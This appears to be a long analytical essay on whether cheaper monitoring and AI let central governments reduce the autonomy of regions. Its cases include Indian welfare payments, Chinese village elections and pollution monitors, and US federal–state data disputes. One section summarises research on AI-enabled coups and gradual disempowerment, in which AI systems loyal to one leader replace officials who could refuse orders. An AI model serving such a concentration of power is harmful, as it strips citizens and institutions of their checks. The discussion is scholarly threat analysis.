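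The village council still registers the worker, and local staff still supervise and measure the work. But they enter everything in the central ministry's software, and the supervisor records attendance with a phone app. The ministry's electronic fund system then credits the wages to her bank account, according to IANS's *Centre Credits Wages Directly Under VB-G RAM G Scheme for Timely Payments* (2026). State officials therefore no longer hold the wages or control much of the identity check. They can still delay a payment by not approving it, but they would find it harder to steal. It is also harder to tell which government gets the political credit, since the worker sees a state officer at the worksite and a central scheme's name on her bank statement.

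### Central money, central data and central delivery

People who describe Indian welfare as centralised may mean that the central government pays for it, holds the records, or delivers it through its own staff and systems. A programme can be centralised in some of these ways but not others.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who knows who is entitled | Who delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central farm payments, since 2019 | Centre | States, from their land records | Centre, into bank accounts |
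| Food rations | Mostly the centre | States, from their household lists | Shops that the states license |
| Rural jobs, since July 2026 | Centre and states | Village councils and state officers, using a central database | Local staff run the work; a central system pays the wages |
| Jharkhand's payments to women, since 2024 | State | State, from applications | State, into bank accounts |

All four schemes use Aadhaar. A fingerprint match confirms only that a woman is who she claims to be, so the central government still needs someone local to find out whether she owns a field, is poor enough for rations or dug a pond yesterday.

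### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The best evidence that biometric payment can work comes from Andhra Pradesh, where the state government ran a scheme with its own cards before Aadhaar was widespread. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Workers and pensioners proved their identity with a fingerprint and collected their money in the village from a bank's local agent. The researchers then surveyed about 8,000 households, according to J-PAL's *Improving Governance Through Biometric Authentication and Secure Payments in India*.

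Two years into the programme, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the new system. Even so, workers there collected their wages six to ten days sooner than workers elsewhere, who waited 34 days on average. They also spent about 20 minutes less collecting each payment, and the time saved was alone worth as much as the cards cost. Leakage, the share of official spending that never reached workers, fell from about 31 to 18 per cent. About nine in ten people who had used both systems preferred the cards.

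These results include the effect of paying people closer to home, so they can't be attributed to biometrics alone. They also come from an unusually capable state. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh put a lot of political and organisational effort into the project and that other states might struggle to copy it. The experiment shows that a state can use the technology to control its own local officials with no central agency involved.

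### Food rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand introduced Aadhaar checks at its ration shops in 2016. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change in areas with about 15 million beneficiaries, again with subdistricts adopting it in random order. Requiring a fingerprint did not by itself measurably reduce corruption, but households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10 per cent less food.

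In mid-2017 the state began using the shops' electronic records to work out how much grain each shopkeeper should have left over, and reduced new deliveries accordingly. This reduced theft, but some shopkeepers passed the cut on to their customers, and the food that households no longer received accounted for between a fifth and a third of the fall in government spending. Over the whole reform, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

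In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object to how the researchers summarised this. They call the result "pain without gain" and argue that the later savings should not change this verdict because the state soon abandoned the cuts. They are right about the fingerprint checks alone, which burdened poor households and saved nothing. The later savings were real, but they came from using the data to control shopkeepers, and a government could do that while still feeding people whose fingerprints fail. Andhra Pradesh had been more lenient and went on paying people who had no card. In a later review of both experiments, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among their recommendations.

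Control of the lists also gave Jharkhand's government power over its citizens. The state announced that it had removed close to 300,000 pensioners from its rolls but refused to publish their names, according to The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable*. Volunteers could check the deletions in one town, but only because local officials gave them a list.

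### Who gets the credit

The policy researcher Yamini Aiyar and the political scientist Louise Tillin are among those who argue that direct transfers weaken the states politically. Voters used to thank their chief minister for welfare, even when the centre had paid for it, because state officials delivered it and state leaders could top it up or rename it. With direct transfers, the centre can deposit money under the prime minister's name without the states' help. Regional parties then lose one of their best ways to win elections, and the centre has less need to bargain with them. Tillin and two colleagues found some support for this in a survey after the 2019 national election, in which voters gave the centre more of the credit for Modi's newer schemes, such as subsidised cooking gas, than for older ones that states ran.

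But state governments soon began using the same bank accounts and Aadhaar numbers for their own cash schemes. PRS Legislative Research, a think tank in Delhi, estimated that twelve states would pay women a total of about 1.7 trillion rupees in 2025–26, more than two and a half times what the centre spends on its farm payments. Only two states had such schemes three years earlier. Hemant Soren's government in Jharkhand began paying women 1,000 rupees a month in August 2024 and promised to raise this to 2,500. His coalition won the state election that November, after he had spent five months in custody on a central agency's charges.

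Cash transfers don't guarantee re-election. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, Jagan Mohan Reddy, built his government around direct transfers and lost badly in 2024, and Mamata Banerjee's party lost West Bengal in 2026 despite its monthly payments to women. A popular scheme also doesn't always strengthen the leader who created it. Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the BJP chief minister of Madhya Pradesh, started paying women in 2023 and won that year's election, but the national party still replaced him. He is now the central minister in charge of rural employment.

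Aiyar and Tillin are probably right that direct payment helps whoever's name is on the money, but that need not be the prime minister. States can compete as long as they have their own money to spend. They may not have it for long, since PRS found that half of the twelve states were already failing to cover their running costs from revenue.

### West Bengal's farmers and labourers

In February 2019 Modi's government began paying farmers 6,000 rupees a year. The centre provided all the money and sent it straight to bank accounts, but it relied on the states to confirm that each applicant owned farmland. West Bengal refused. Its chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, wanted the centre to send the money through her government. About two million of the state's farmers registered online, and for two years none of them was paid.

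Refusing to check applications for the federal farm payments carried little political risk for Mamata Banerjee, West Bengal's chief minister, because the state had its own farm payments. Modi made the missing money an issue in the 2021 state election, and she agreed to check the applications shortly before the vote. The first 700,000 farmers received their money that May, just after she won comfortably. The centre has since been paying states to link their land records to a national register of farmers. That should make another refusal less effective, although the states still update the records.

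The dispute over rural jobs shows the centre's leverage. In March 2022 it stopped funding West Bengal's rural jobs programme after its inspectors reported corruption in a few districts, which cut off workers across the state. Banerjee's government eventually paid the wage arrears itself and started a smaller jobs scheme. In June 2025 the Calcutta High Court ordered the centre to resume the programme, and in October the Supreme Court let the order stand. The centre then offered to restart it on conditions that Banerjee rejected.

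The programme resumed only in June 2026, after the BJP won the state. As in Hungary and Poland, a change of government released the money after years of argument had failed to do so. On 15 June the new chief minister announced an allocation of 85 billion rupees, according to The Pioneer's *Centre allocates Rs 8,500 crore for West Bengal under VB-G RAM G* (2026).

Even with a friendly state government, the money moved slowly. IANS's *Bengal BJP govt enforces strict monitoring of central schemes* (2026) reported that the state had ordered identity checks on every active worker and a complete revision of 25.6 million job-card records. The Bengali newspaper Bartaman Patrika (2026) reported that work had begun in only 33 of more than 3,000 village councils by mid-June, and that the centre's first wage payment in four and a half years, made in early August, was 10 million rupees. That would pay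 for roughly 35,000 days of work in a state of about 100 million people. Central money and a central payment system could do little until local officials had organised some work.

### The rural employment law of 2025

In December 2025 parliament replaced the employment guarantee with a new one, called VB-G RAM G, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The act (India Code, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, 2025) raises the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of work a year. It also requires most states to pay 40 per cent of the total cost, and north-eastern and Himalayan states to pay 10 per cent. The centre previously paid all the wages for unskilled work and three quarters of the cost of materials.

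The old scheme expanded with demand, at least on paper. Under the new one, the centre sets each state's allocation every year, and a state that spends more must cover the excess. The centre also sets the wage rate and can stop a state's funds if a complaint of misuse appears justified. States still appoint the officers, and village councils still register households and run at least half of the work by value. Every state must name its scheme after Modi's slogan "Viksit Bharat" (developed India), which lets the centre keep claiming credit even though the states now pay a larger share.

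According to Sangeetha's *VB G RAM G* (2026), the states' annual cost will rise about fourfold, to 353 billion rupees. The centre has budgeted 957 billion and expects total spending above 1.5 trillion, which implies a higher cost to the states of around 550 billion. Some states may be planning to pay less than their share. IANS's *VB-G RAM G to roll out from July 1* (2026) reported that Rajasthan, for example, committed 40 billion rupees alongside 75.8 billion from the centre. That is about 35 per cent of the total, although the state may add more later.

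Because the states now fund part of the wages, a state that is short of money can delay them again, which the designers of cost sharing may not have wanted. Direct payment from the centre had made such delays much harder. When Chouhan released the first instalment in July, he urged the states to pay their share on time so that workers would not have to wait, according to IANS's *Centre releases Rs 25,863 crore to states under VB-G-RAM-G scheme* (2026).

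The scheme has started slowly. The business news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) reported that employment fell by half in July, and that central officials blamed the sowing season and delays in moving from the old scheme. IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026), citing a government factsheet, reported that the scheme had provided 317 million days of work by 24 September. At that pace it would provide about 1.3 billion days a year, less than half the old scheme's total for 2024–25. The comparison is a little unfair because demand for this work always drops during the monsoon. But states also have a new reason to offer less of it, and figures from the first few months don't show how much each factor matters.

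### Biometric attendance and AI audits

The act requires supervisors to record attendance daily with a biometric system. Its aims include using AI for "planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation", though it leaves regular audits of the work to village assemblies. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the software will flag possible irregularities and analyse trends, while people decide whether to approve or reject projects.

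Earlier attempts to monitor worksites from Delhi did not go well. The old scheme's attendance app required supervisors to upload photographs of the workers. In July 2025 the ministry admitted that some had sent irrelevant pictures or photographs of other photographs, and it told village, district and state staff to check the images by hand. The centre therefore depended on the states' own officials to find out whether local supervisors were deceiving it.

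On 23 October 2026 Chouhan launched a new version of the app, which the ministry developed with help from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). Jagran's *अब नहीं मारी जाएगी असली मजदूरों की हक की कमाई* (2026) reports that it uses AI to verify workers' faces and can record attendance offline. It may well catch the cruder tricks, but Jharkhand's experience suggests also watching how many real workers it turns away. Face verification also doesn't measure how much earth someone moved. The act still requires technical staff to measure the work on site before the woman at the pond can be paid, and the states have to supply those staff.

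## The cost of watching local officials as a reason for decentralization

India's central government developed an attendance app because it could not tell from Delhi whether village supervisors were listing workers who did not exist. A government with this problem can also give up some control and let local voters or a regional government supervise the officials. People in the village can see whether a pond was dug and know who dug it. But they will also press officials to do what the village wants, which may not be what the capital wants.

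The monitoring-cost argument holds that central governments share power partly because watching local officials is expensive, so cheaper monitoring removes one of their reasons to share it. Suppose an unsupervised official costs the centre 10 units a year in theft and neglected work. An official who answers to local voters works harder but ignores the centre's unpopular orders, so the centre loses 4. Supervision from the capital would prevent both losses but cost 6, so the centre does best to let the voters supervise. If the cost of supervision falls to 3 and nothing else changes, the centre does better to take the power back.

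Central governments also share power for other reasons. Quebec, for example, has its powers mainly because Quebeckers insist on them, and Ottawa could not change that by watching Quebec's officials more closely.

A government has to monitor citizens, for example to learn who owes tax; officials, to learn whether the tax collector takes bribes; and local conditions, such as whether a village needs an irrigation ditch more than a school. Technology rarely makes all three easier to monitor. Fingerprint checks help to identify citizens, and an air-quality monitor can reveal that a mayor is ignoring polluters, but neither will show whether the village needs a ditch. A central government that could watch its officials closely but knew little about local conditions would still want them to make many decisions, though it would have less need of local voters to keep them honest.

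### Why China introduced village elections

In the 1980s about 700,000 village governments managed the daily lives of nearly a billion Chinese people. Villagers complained that their officials neglected public works and profited from village land. Beijing relied on the same officials to enforce the One Child Policy, but it could not afford enough staff to check on them. In 1987 Peng Zhen, a leader of the national legislature, said the government could not supervise rural officials, "not even if we had 48 hours a day". A law passed that year required provinces to introduce elected village committees, and by the late 1990s the vast majority of villages had held elections. The Communist Party still appointed a party secretary in each village, who shared power with the elected chairman.

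Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, argue that village elections were a cheap substitute for supervision from above. If so, elected chairmen should do better at tasks that villagers wanted done and worse at those that only Beijing wanted done. To test this, they collected administrative records from 217 villages for 1986 to 2005. Higher governments decided when each village started elections. Within provinces, the timing had no measurable relation to any of sixteen village characteristics, such as income and earlier public spending. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues could therefore compare changes in villages that already held elections with changes in villages that did not yet.

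| What the records measure | What villagers wanted | Average per village | Change after elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public works that villagers paid for | More | 94,600 yuan a year | 166,040 yuan more |
| Village land leased to businesses | Less | 7.4 hectares | 4.1 hectares less |
| Exemptions from the One Child Policy | More | One every two years | One extra every ten years |
| Chance that a higher government takes village land | Lower | 2% a year | 1.3 percentage points lower |

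All four changes are in the direction villagers wanted. The increase in public works is larger than the average because villages had spent almost nothing before the elections and then spent heavily for a while. The two results on land are less certain, since each narrowly fails even a lenient test of statistical significance. Aid and building funds from higher levels of government did not change, so those governments were probably not just favouring villages that had elections.

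The elections also gave the chairmen some real power. Of four important types of decision, such as how to spend village funds, the number that chairmen signed without the party secretary rose by 22 per cent. Chairmen who granted more One Child exemptions were more likely to win re-election. Beijing thus got better local government but weaker enforcement of its own policies.

### How villages lost their autonomy

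In 2003 a national reform barred villages from charging fees for public works and promised money from higher governments instead. County governments, which supervise the villages, then added their own controls. Many required villages to ask permission before spending their money. Some placed university graduates in village offices or had county officials spend a day or two a week there. Village elections continued, but the elected chairmen had less to decide.

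Martinez-Bravo and colleagues expected counties to tighten control most where they had the most capacity to do so and where villages were easy to reach. They had the necessary data for 101 villages from 2002 to 2017. They measured a county's capacity by its revenue as a share of the local economy, which rose on average from 3.9 to 5.45 per cent. In villages near the county seat, an increase of about 3 percentage points was associated with a drop of roughly 0.5 in the number of decisions, out of four, that the chairman could sign alone. In a village 2.7 times as far away, the drop was about a third smaller. Most of the decisions that chairmen could no longer sign alone now needed the party secretary's signature as well.

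The study identifies the effects of introducing elections fairly well, because villages had no say in the timing. Its evidence on the loss of autonomy is weaker, since counties with rising revenue may have differed from the rest in other ways. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues checked many possible differences, including county size and the village's economic importance. They also found that county party secretaries too old to expect promotion left villages more autonomy, but this did not account for the main result. The effect of distance is hard to explain without some cost of supervision. But a comparison between villages cannot show why Beijing changed its policy for all of them in 2003. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues call bureaucratic capacity a "necessary enabler" of central control and accept that political priorities may also have mattered.

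The study also measures revenue rather than the price of monitoring. Counties became rich enough to pay for supervision, mostly by people, but that supervision may not have become cheaper. In Indonesia, Suharto's government similarly began to curtail the powers of elected village leaders in 1979 as oil revenue rose. These cases show what governments may do when they can afford more supervision, but it is an inference that they would do the same when technology makes it cheaper.

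### Air-pollution monitors

China's air-quality monitors are a more direct test, because the technology changed. Mayors' chances of promotion depended partly on meeting pollution targets, and for years their own cities had reported the figures. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of dust and soot in the air, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, cities had been hiding about a quarter of this pollution. The study found more underreporting in poorer and dirtier cities. *Replication* (Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney, 2024) reproduced the 35 per cent jump and found no matching jump in satellite data for the full sample, as expected if only the reporting had changed.

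More accurate figures also led to more enforcement. In 2015 the central government installed 552 pollution monitors in 177 cities that had none. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that cities then punished more polluters near the monitors. La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, confirmed the result, finding that being within 10 kilometres of a monitor raised a firm's chance of a penalty by 0.33 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.46 per cent. A 2020 version of Axbard and Deng's paper estimated that each extra monitor increased a city's enforcement by about 20 per cent and reduced its pollution by about 3 per cent.

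The monitors worked only where the mayor could still hope for promotion. The information they provided therefore did little by itself, but Beijing could use it because it controlled the mayors' careers. A German chancellor or an American president has no such control over the head of a regional government.

Even with better monitoring, Beijing set the targets and cities still chose which factories to inspect and fine, though they found the targets harder to ignore. This complicates the monitoring-cost argument, because a central government that can check results may be more willing to leave the methods to local officials.

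### How cities fought back

Local officials soon began manipulating air-quality readings. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment. Others did reduce pollution, but *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* finds that cities concentrated on the areas around automatic monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 per cent compared with other areas. River monitoring had a similar flaw, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*. Stations detect only pollution from upstream, so officials were strict with factories just upstream and neglected those downstream.

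In 2016 the central government tried to stop the tampering by handing nearly 1,500 air-monitoring stations to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that cities responded by buying the firms' goodwill. Cities became much more likely to give other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air while satellite readings stayed the same, and penalties for nearby polluters fell. By a rough calculation, these deals undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities that made them.

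Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, is not fully convinced, because a city might hire the firm that already works there for convenience. Satellite readings averaged over 10 kilometres could also miss a real improvement close to a station if factories had moved a short distance away. Yang adds that the reform at least made cheating more expensive, since cities now had to award contracts in return. Collusion did occur in at least one city, Linfen, where, in a 2018 case, the authorities detained sixteen people, including environmental officials and staff of the private operator, for tampering with monitors.

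From 2016, China also moved some authority upwards by transferring local environmental agencies from county to city control. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* finds that this could reduce air pollution, more likely by freeing the agencies from local elites than by giving them more resources. The transfer fits the monitoring-cost argument only loosely, because authority moved up one level rather than to Beijing.

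Federations have trouble with local monitoring too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors in the United States for signs that local agencies were skipping measurements when they expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts.

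### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

The pollution monitors measured one thing at fixed points, but AI might also help a centre learn local conditions and use far more information. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning could not work because the necessary knowledge was scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this would still be true if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do.

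The model concerns a firm with a headquarters and several local managers, like a chain of cafés. Whoever owns a café's ovens and premises has the final say over how to use them. Managers and headquarters also make efforts that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They work harder when they expect to keep more of the benefit. A manager who owns the café has a fallback if talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to make the effort. Central ownership removes her fallback but lets headquarters coordinate the cafés.

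AI affects this choice first by making local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that if only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the café, however valuable coordination would be, because headquarters could do nothing useful with the ovens without her. Once sales records and AI let headquarters copy her knowledge, it can run the café without her, and the value of coordination starts to affect who should own it. Mrs. Fields Cookies did a simple version of this in the 1980s, when it used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

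AI also increases the number of cafés that headquarters can handle at once. The model calls the total number *N* and the number that headquarters can coordinate *K*. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

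The first factor appears because headquarters gains only from the cafés it can coordinate, while local ownership motivates every manager. The α term comes from the managers' fallback.

Suppose there are ten cafés, coordination makes effort 1.5 times as valuable (λ = 1.5), and a manager on their own could get a fifth of the ordinary value (α = 0.2).

| Cafés that headquarters can coordinate | λ must exceed | Is 1.5 enough? |
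|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | No |
| 5 | 2.49 | No |
| 8 | 1.56 | No |
| 9 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.24 | Yes |

Better information processing can therefore make headquarters the better choice even if coordination becomes no more valuable. A "no" in the table doesn't prove that local ownership is better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The example also assumes that headquarters already has the managers' knowledge.

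Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to produce larger firms with less local autonomy. They point out that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. That is consistent with their model, but most of the rise came before the kind of AI they describe, and computers were only one of its possible causes.

### Goldfarb's reply

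In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI could centralise firms but thinks it could equally decentralise them. Headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy. In a franchise, the head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out much of the local manager's work. If AI gives a café owner the head office's skills, she may no longer need the franchise. AI could also let one person do the work of a department, and it may spread too widely for large organisations to keep an advantage. Goldfarb cites surveys in which 40 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI by late 2024.

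Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outwards from headquarters, but they think headquarters will still have the advantage where local decisions strongly affect one another. This seems to be the main point of disagreement. Cafés in different towns barely affect each other, whereas a failure at one region's power station can cause a blackout in the next. So AI might help regions run their own schools and still strengthen the case for a central grid operator.

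Their paper also lists conditions that favour local decisions:

- Some knowledge remains hard to record, especially about rare situations for which there is little data.
- A decision may have to happen faster than a message can travel, which is why rovers on Mars steer themselves.
- Conditions may be changing quickly, so that the person on the spot has to react first.
- Laws may require human judgement or forbid large central pools of data, and people may simply want a person to decide.

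Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves. The legal limits depend on politics, and a central government can often change the laws that restrain it.

### From firms to governments

Goldfarb doubts that this model supports conclusions about whole political systems, and several of its assumptions do fail there. In the model, headquarters and managers together choose the arrangement that produces the most in total. But a central government may take over a power for its own gain even if the country as a whole loses, and a region may keep a power that the centre would use better.

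Governments also lack an agreed measure of what counts as better. A café's owner can measure its success by sales, but Beijing saw an exemption from the One Child Policy as a failure of enforcement, while the family saw it as permission to have a child. Better information could not have settled which of them was right. Such conflicts are often why people wanted separate governments, and a model that adds everyone's gains together hides them.

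Knowledge is also harder to transfer when the people who have it expect the centre to use it against them. China's cities had a strong incentive to falsify their readings. A café manager could falsify her reports too, but her actual sales eventually show up in the till. An over-centralised chain can also lose customers to a rival, but most citizens can't easily change governments, so a government can repeat the same mistake for much longer.

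Goldfarb's points apply reasonably well to governments. A small region could use AI to check a contractor's accounts or draft a complicated law without borrowing experts from the capital. Biometric cards had already helped Andhra Pradesh's state government in this way.

### Autonomy for convenience and autonomy by right

Critics of the monitoring-cost argument can say that the village study has little to do with federalism, because Chinese villages are not members of a federation. Beijing let villages elect their chairmen because elections were convenient, and it could reduce the chairmen's role when they no longer were. A German Land or an American state has its powers by right.

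They are right about formal powers, because nothing in the Chinese evidence suggests that better monitoring would let a federal centre abolish a region's right to make laws. Switzerland's cantons lost much of their lawmaking power through constitutional amendments, not because the federal government could monitor them better.

The distinction is less clear in practice because some rights began as conveniences. Prussia, for example, kept Saxony's government partly to avoid the expense of replacing its officials. If monitoring and administration become cheaper, Saxony's autonomy has to rest on the constitution, the courts and the other Länder.

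The villages also kept their legal right to vote but lost the control over money and decisions that it had once brought. Regions in a federation have informal power of this kind too, for example when their officials apply an unpopular law slowly. Better monitoring would weaken that power, much as a higher chance of detection strengthens the centre in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model. California would lose little, because it openly refuses to help with deportations. A Land whose officials quietly neglect a federal law has more to lose, because it has no right to refuse and depends partly on the federal government not noticing.

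## Whether AI could end the centre's dependence on regional governments

Better monitoring makes it harder for regional officials to neglect a central law unnoticed, but somebody still has to carry the law out. If AI did that work for the centre, regions would lose the leverage they get from being needed. The argument that this would leave them defenceless has four premises:

1. The centre needs subunits' people and records in order to govern.
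2. AI can do enough of that work for the centre to manage without them.
3. Subunits have no other way to restore the balance.
4. Their formal powers will not hold once the centre no longer needs them.

### The same argument about rulers and citizens

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the point that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that surpassed human experts could replace these people with systems loyal to one leader. Governments also lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let them do so, perhaps only against their opponents. The paper concerns AI far more capable than that of 2025.

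Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken citizens' influence over government without anyone plotting it. In their view, states have served their citizens largely because they needed their taxes, labour and military service. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and staffed its security forces, elections could continue while the government had less and less reason to care what voters wanted.

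Both works are about a ruler's dependence on people, so they apply to federalism only by extension. The claims about dependence and automation extend easily, since a sheriff's deputy can refuse an order just as any other official can. However, a president can't replace Minnesota's police with AI, because he doesn't employ them, so he can only make them unnecessary. The claims that regions have no other defence and that their formal powers will fail are harder to extend, because a regional government has courts, money and lawyers, and can buy its own AI.

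### What the centre still needs

Central governments depend on regions for only part of what they do. They already collect income tax, fine large companies and arrest regional leaders without much regional help. They need regions mainly to enforce laws that involve finding and dealing with a great many people, such as Prohibition and deportation laws. AI could change the balance between centre and regions most in that kind of work.

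### How much of an officer's work AI could do

Suppose a federal agency spends 100 officer-hours on a batch of arrests. Finding the people and doing the paperwork take 70 hours, and travelling, making the arrests and moving the prisoners take 30. If AI cuts the 70 hours by 90 per cent, to 7, the batch takes 37 hours and the same officers can make 2.7 times as many arrests. Even if AI cut the 70 hours to zero, the officers could make at most 3.3 times as many arrests, because the other 30 hours would remain unless machines did the physical work too.

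| Desk work per 100 hours | Output if AI cuts desk work by 90% | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 70 hours | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 90 hours | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The 70–30 split is an assumption, but the result is a useful rough guide. If immigration enforcement without local help would take 90,000 federal officers, a gain of 2.7 times would cut that to about 33,000, not far above the 22,000 ICE already has. The same gain would let the federal government's 120,000 officers do the work of about 324,000, still well short of the states' roughly 800,000. AI of this kind could let Washington enforce one law it cared about without the states' help, but not take over ordinary policing.

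Robots could raise the cap. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. But it also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Arresting someone who resists in a stairwell is probably one of the harder tasks for a robot.

In 2026, finding people is the most automated part of the work. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems used for surveillance, welfare checks and military targeting. One, a camera network made by the American company Flock Safety, reads licence plates in more than 6,000 cities. Another, used by 13 British police forces, scans faces in the street from vans. According to the news site 404 Media, ICE has Palantir software that puts possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address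 is to be current.

Current AI can also do much of the reading, comparing and drafting in a government office, though officials usually still sign the decisions. It does not always outperform the people it would replace. Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud but dropped it after it performed worse in tests than the existing method and wrongly flagged foreigners more often. But that trial was in 2023 and used a far simpler model than those available now.

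People still do nearly all the physical work. The American military used human soldiers to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that it reportedly also used the AI model Claude in the raid.

Automated surveillance can increase the demand for officers. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines medical, location, biometric and phone data on the Uyghur minority. According to Sania and colleagues, the platform used simple rules rather than machine learning to decide whom to detain. The regional government meanwhile advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year, because a system that flags thousands of people requires officers to question them.

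### The dispute over voter rolls

AI can search only the records it has access to, and American states hold many that the federal government wants. State voter rolls list names, birth dates and home addresses, and often driver's licence or Social Security numbers. According to *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026), the Justice Department demanded the complete rolls of 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied. The Justice Department gave their files to the Department of Homeland Security, which checked them against SAVE, a federal database of citizenship records, and arranged to share them with ICE's investigative arm. States in the programme agreed to remove ineligible voters within 45 days of the Justice Department flagging them.

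The government had expanded the SAVE database by linking it to Social Security data and adding US-born citizens (OPB's *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026)). In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the expansion unlawful, partly because the agencies had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable". In September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let the government use the database for now (CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026)).

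On 9 October Sooknanan struck down the Justice Department's wider policy of checking state voter rolls and pressing states to remove voters (CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026)). She found that the policy had already led states to remove American citizens from the rolls. The department may not use even the files that states gave it willingly as part of this programme, but states may still use SAVE themselves.

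States that refused to hand over their voter rolls did even better. In June the Sixth Circuit, the first appeals court to decide, ruled for Michigan (CBS News, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*, 2026). By 10 November the Justice Department had lost all 28 cases that courts had decided (Childers, *DOJ ends winless in voter roll crusade*, 2026). Rivas and Childers write for a site founded by a prominent Democratic election lawyer, but News From The States also concluded that the effort had mostly failed (*Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms*, 2026).

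The administration has also tried to do without the states' voter lists. In March 2026 Trump ordered Homeland Security to compile its own list of eligible voters in each state and sought to limit who could receive a ballot by mail. Nearly two dozen states persuaded a judge to halt the order in June (Casey (2026), in *Federal judge halts Trump's election executive order*). The Supreme Court lifted that block on 24 August because the agencies had not yet issued final rules, without deciding whether the order was lawful, according to Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026). The Court's decision applies while the appeal continues (National Constitution Center (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*).

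States do not have to use the federal list to check their own rolls (Lucas 2026, in *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?*). State and local officials also run the polling stations, so the list has little effect there without their help. Mail ballots are more exposed because the federal Postal Service carries them.

### Medicaid and driver records

States had less success with Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They enrol the patients but report patients' details to the federal health department, so Washington already had a copy. In August 2025, in a suit by 20 states, Judge Vince Chhabria barred the department from sharing those states' data for immigration enforcement (Bloomberg Government's *Trump HHS Blocked From Providing Medicaid Data to ICE* (2025)). But from January 2026 he allowed it to share six kinds of basic information, including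 a patient's immigration status, phone number and address (Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*), the last of which is most of what ICE needs to find someone.

In March the states told Judge Chhabria that ICE appeared to have received forbidden data on citizens and permanent residents. The government agreed in April to stop using 22 states' data until he clarified the order, according to Law360's *California et al v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. On 3 September he ruled that immigration authorities could not have the records of people with valid visas (Becker's, *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026)). The states had an order in their favour for most of this time, but they could not see what was happening on federal computers.

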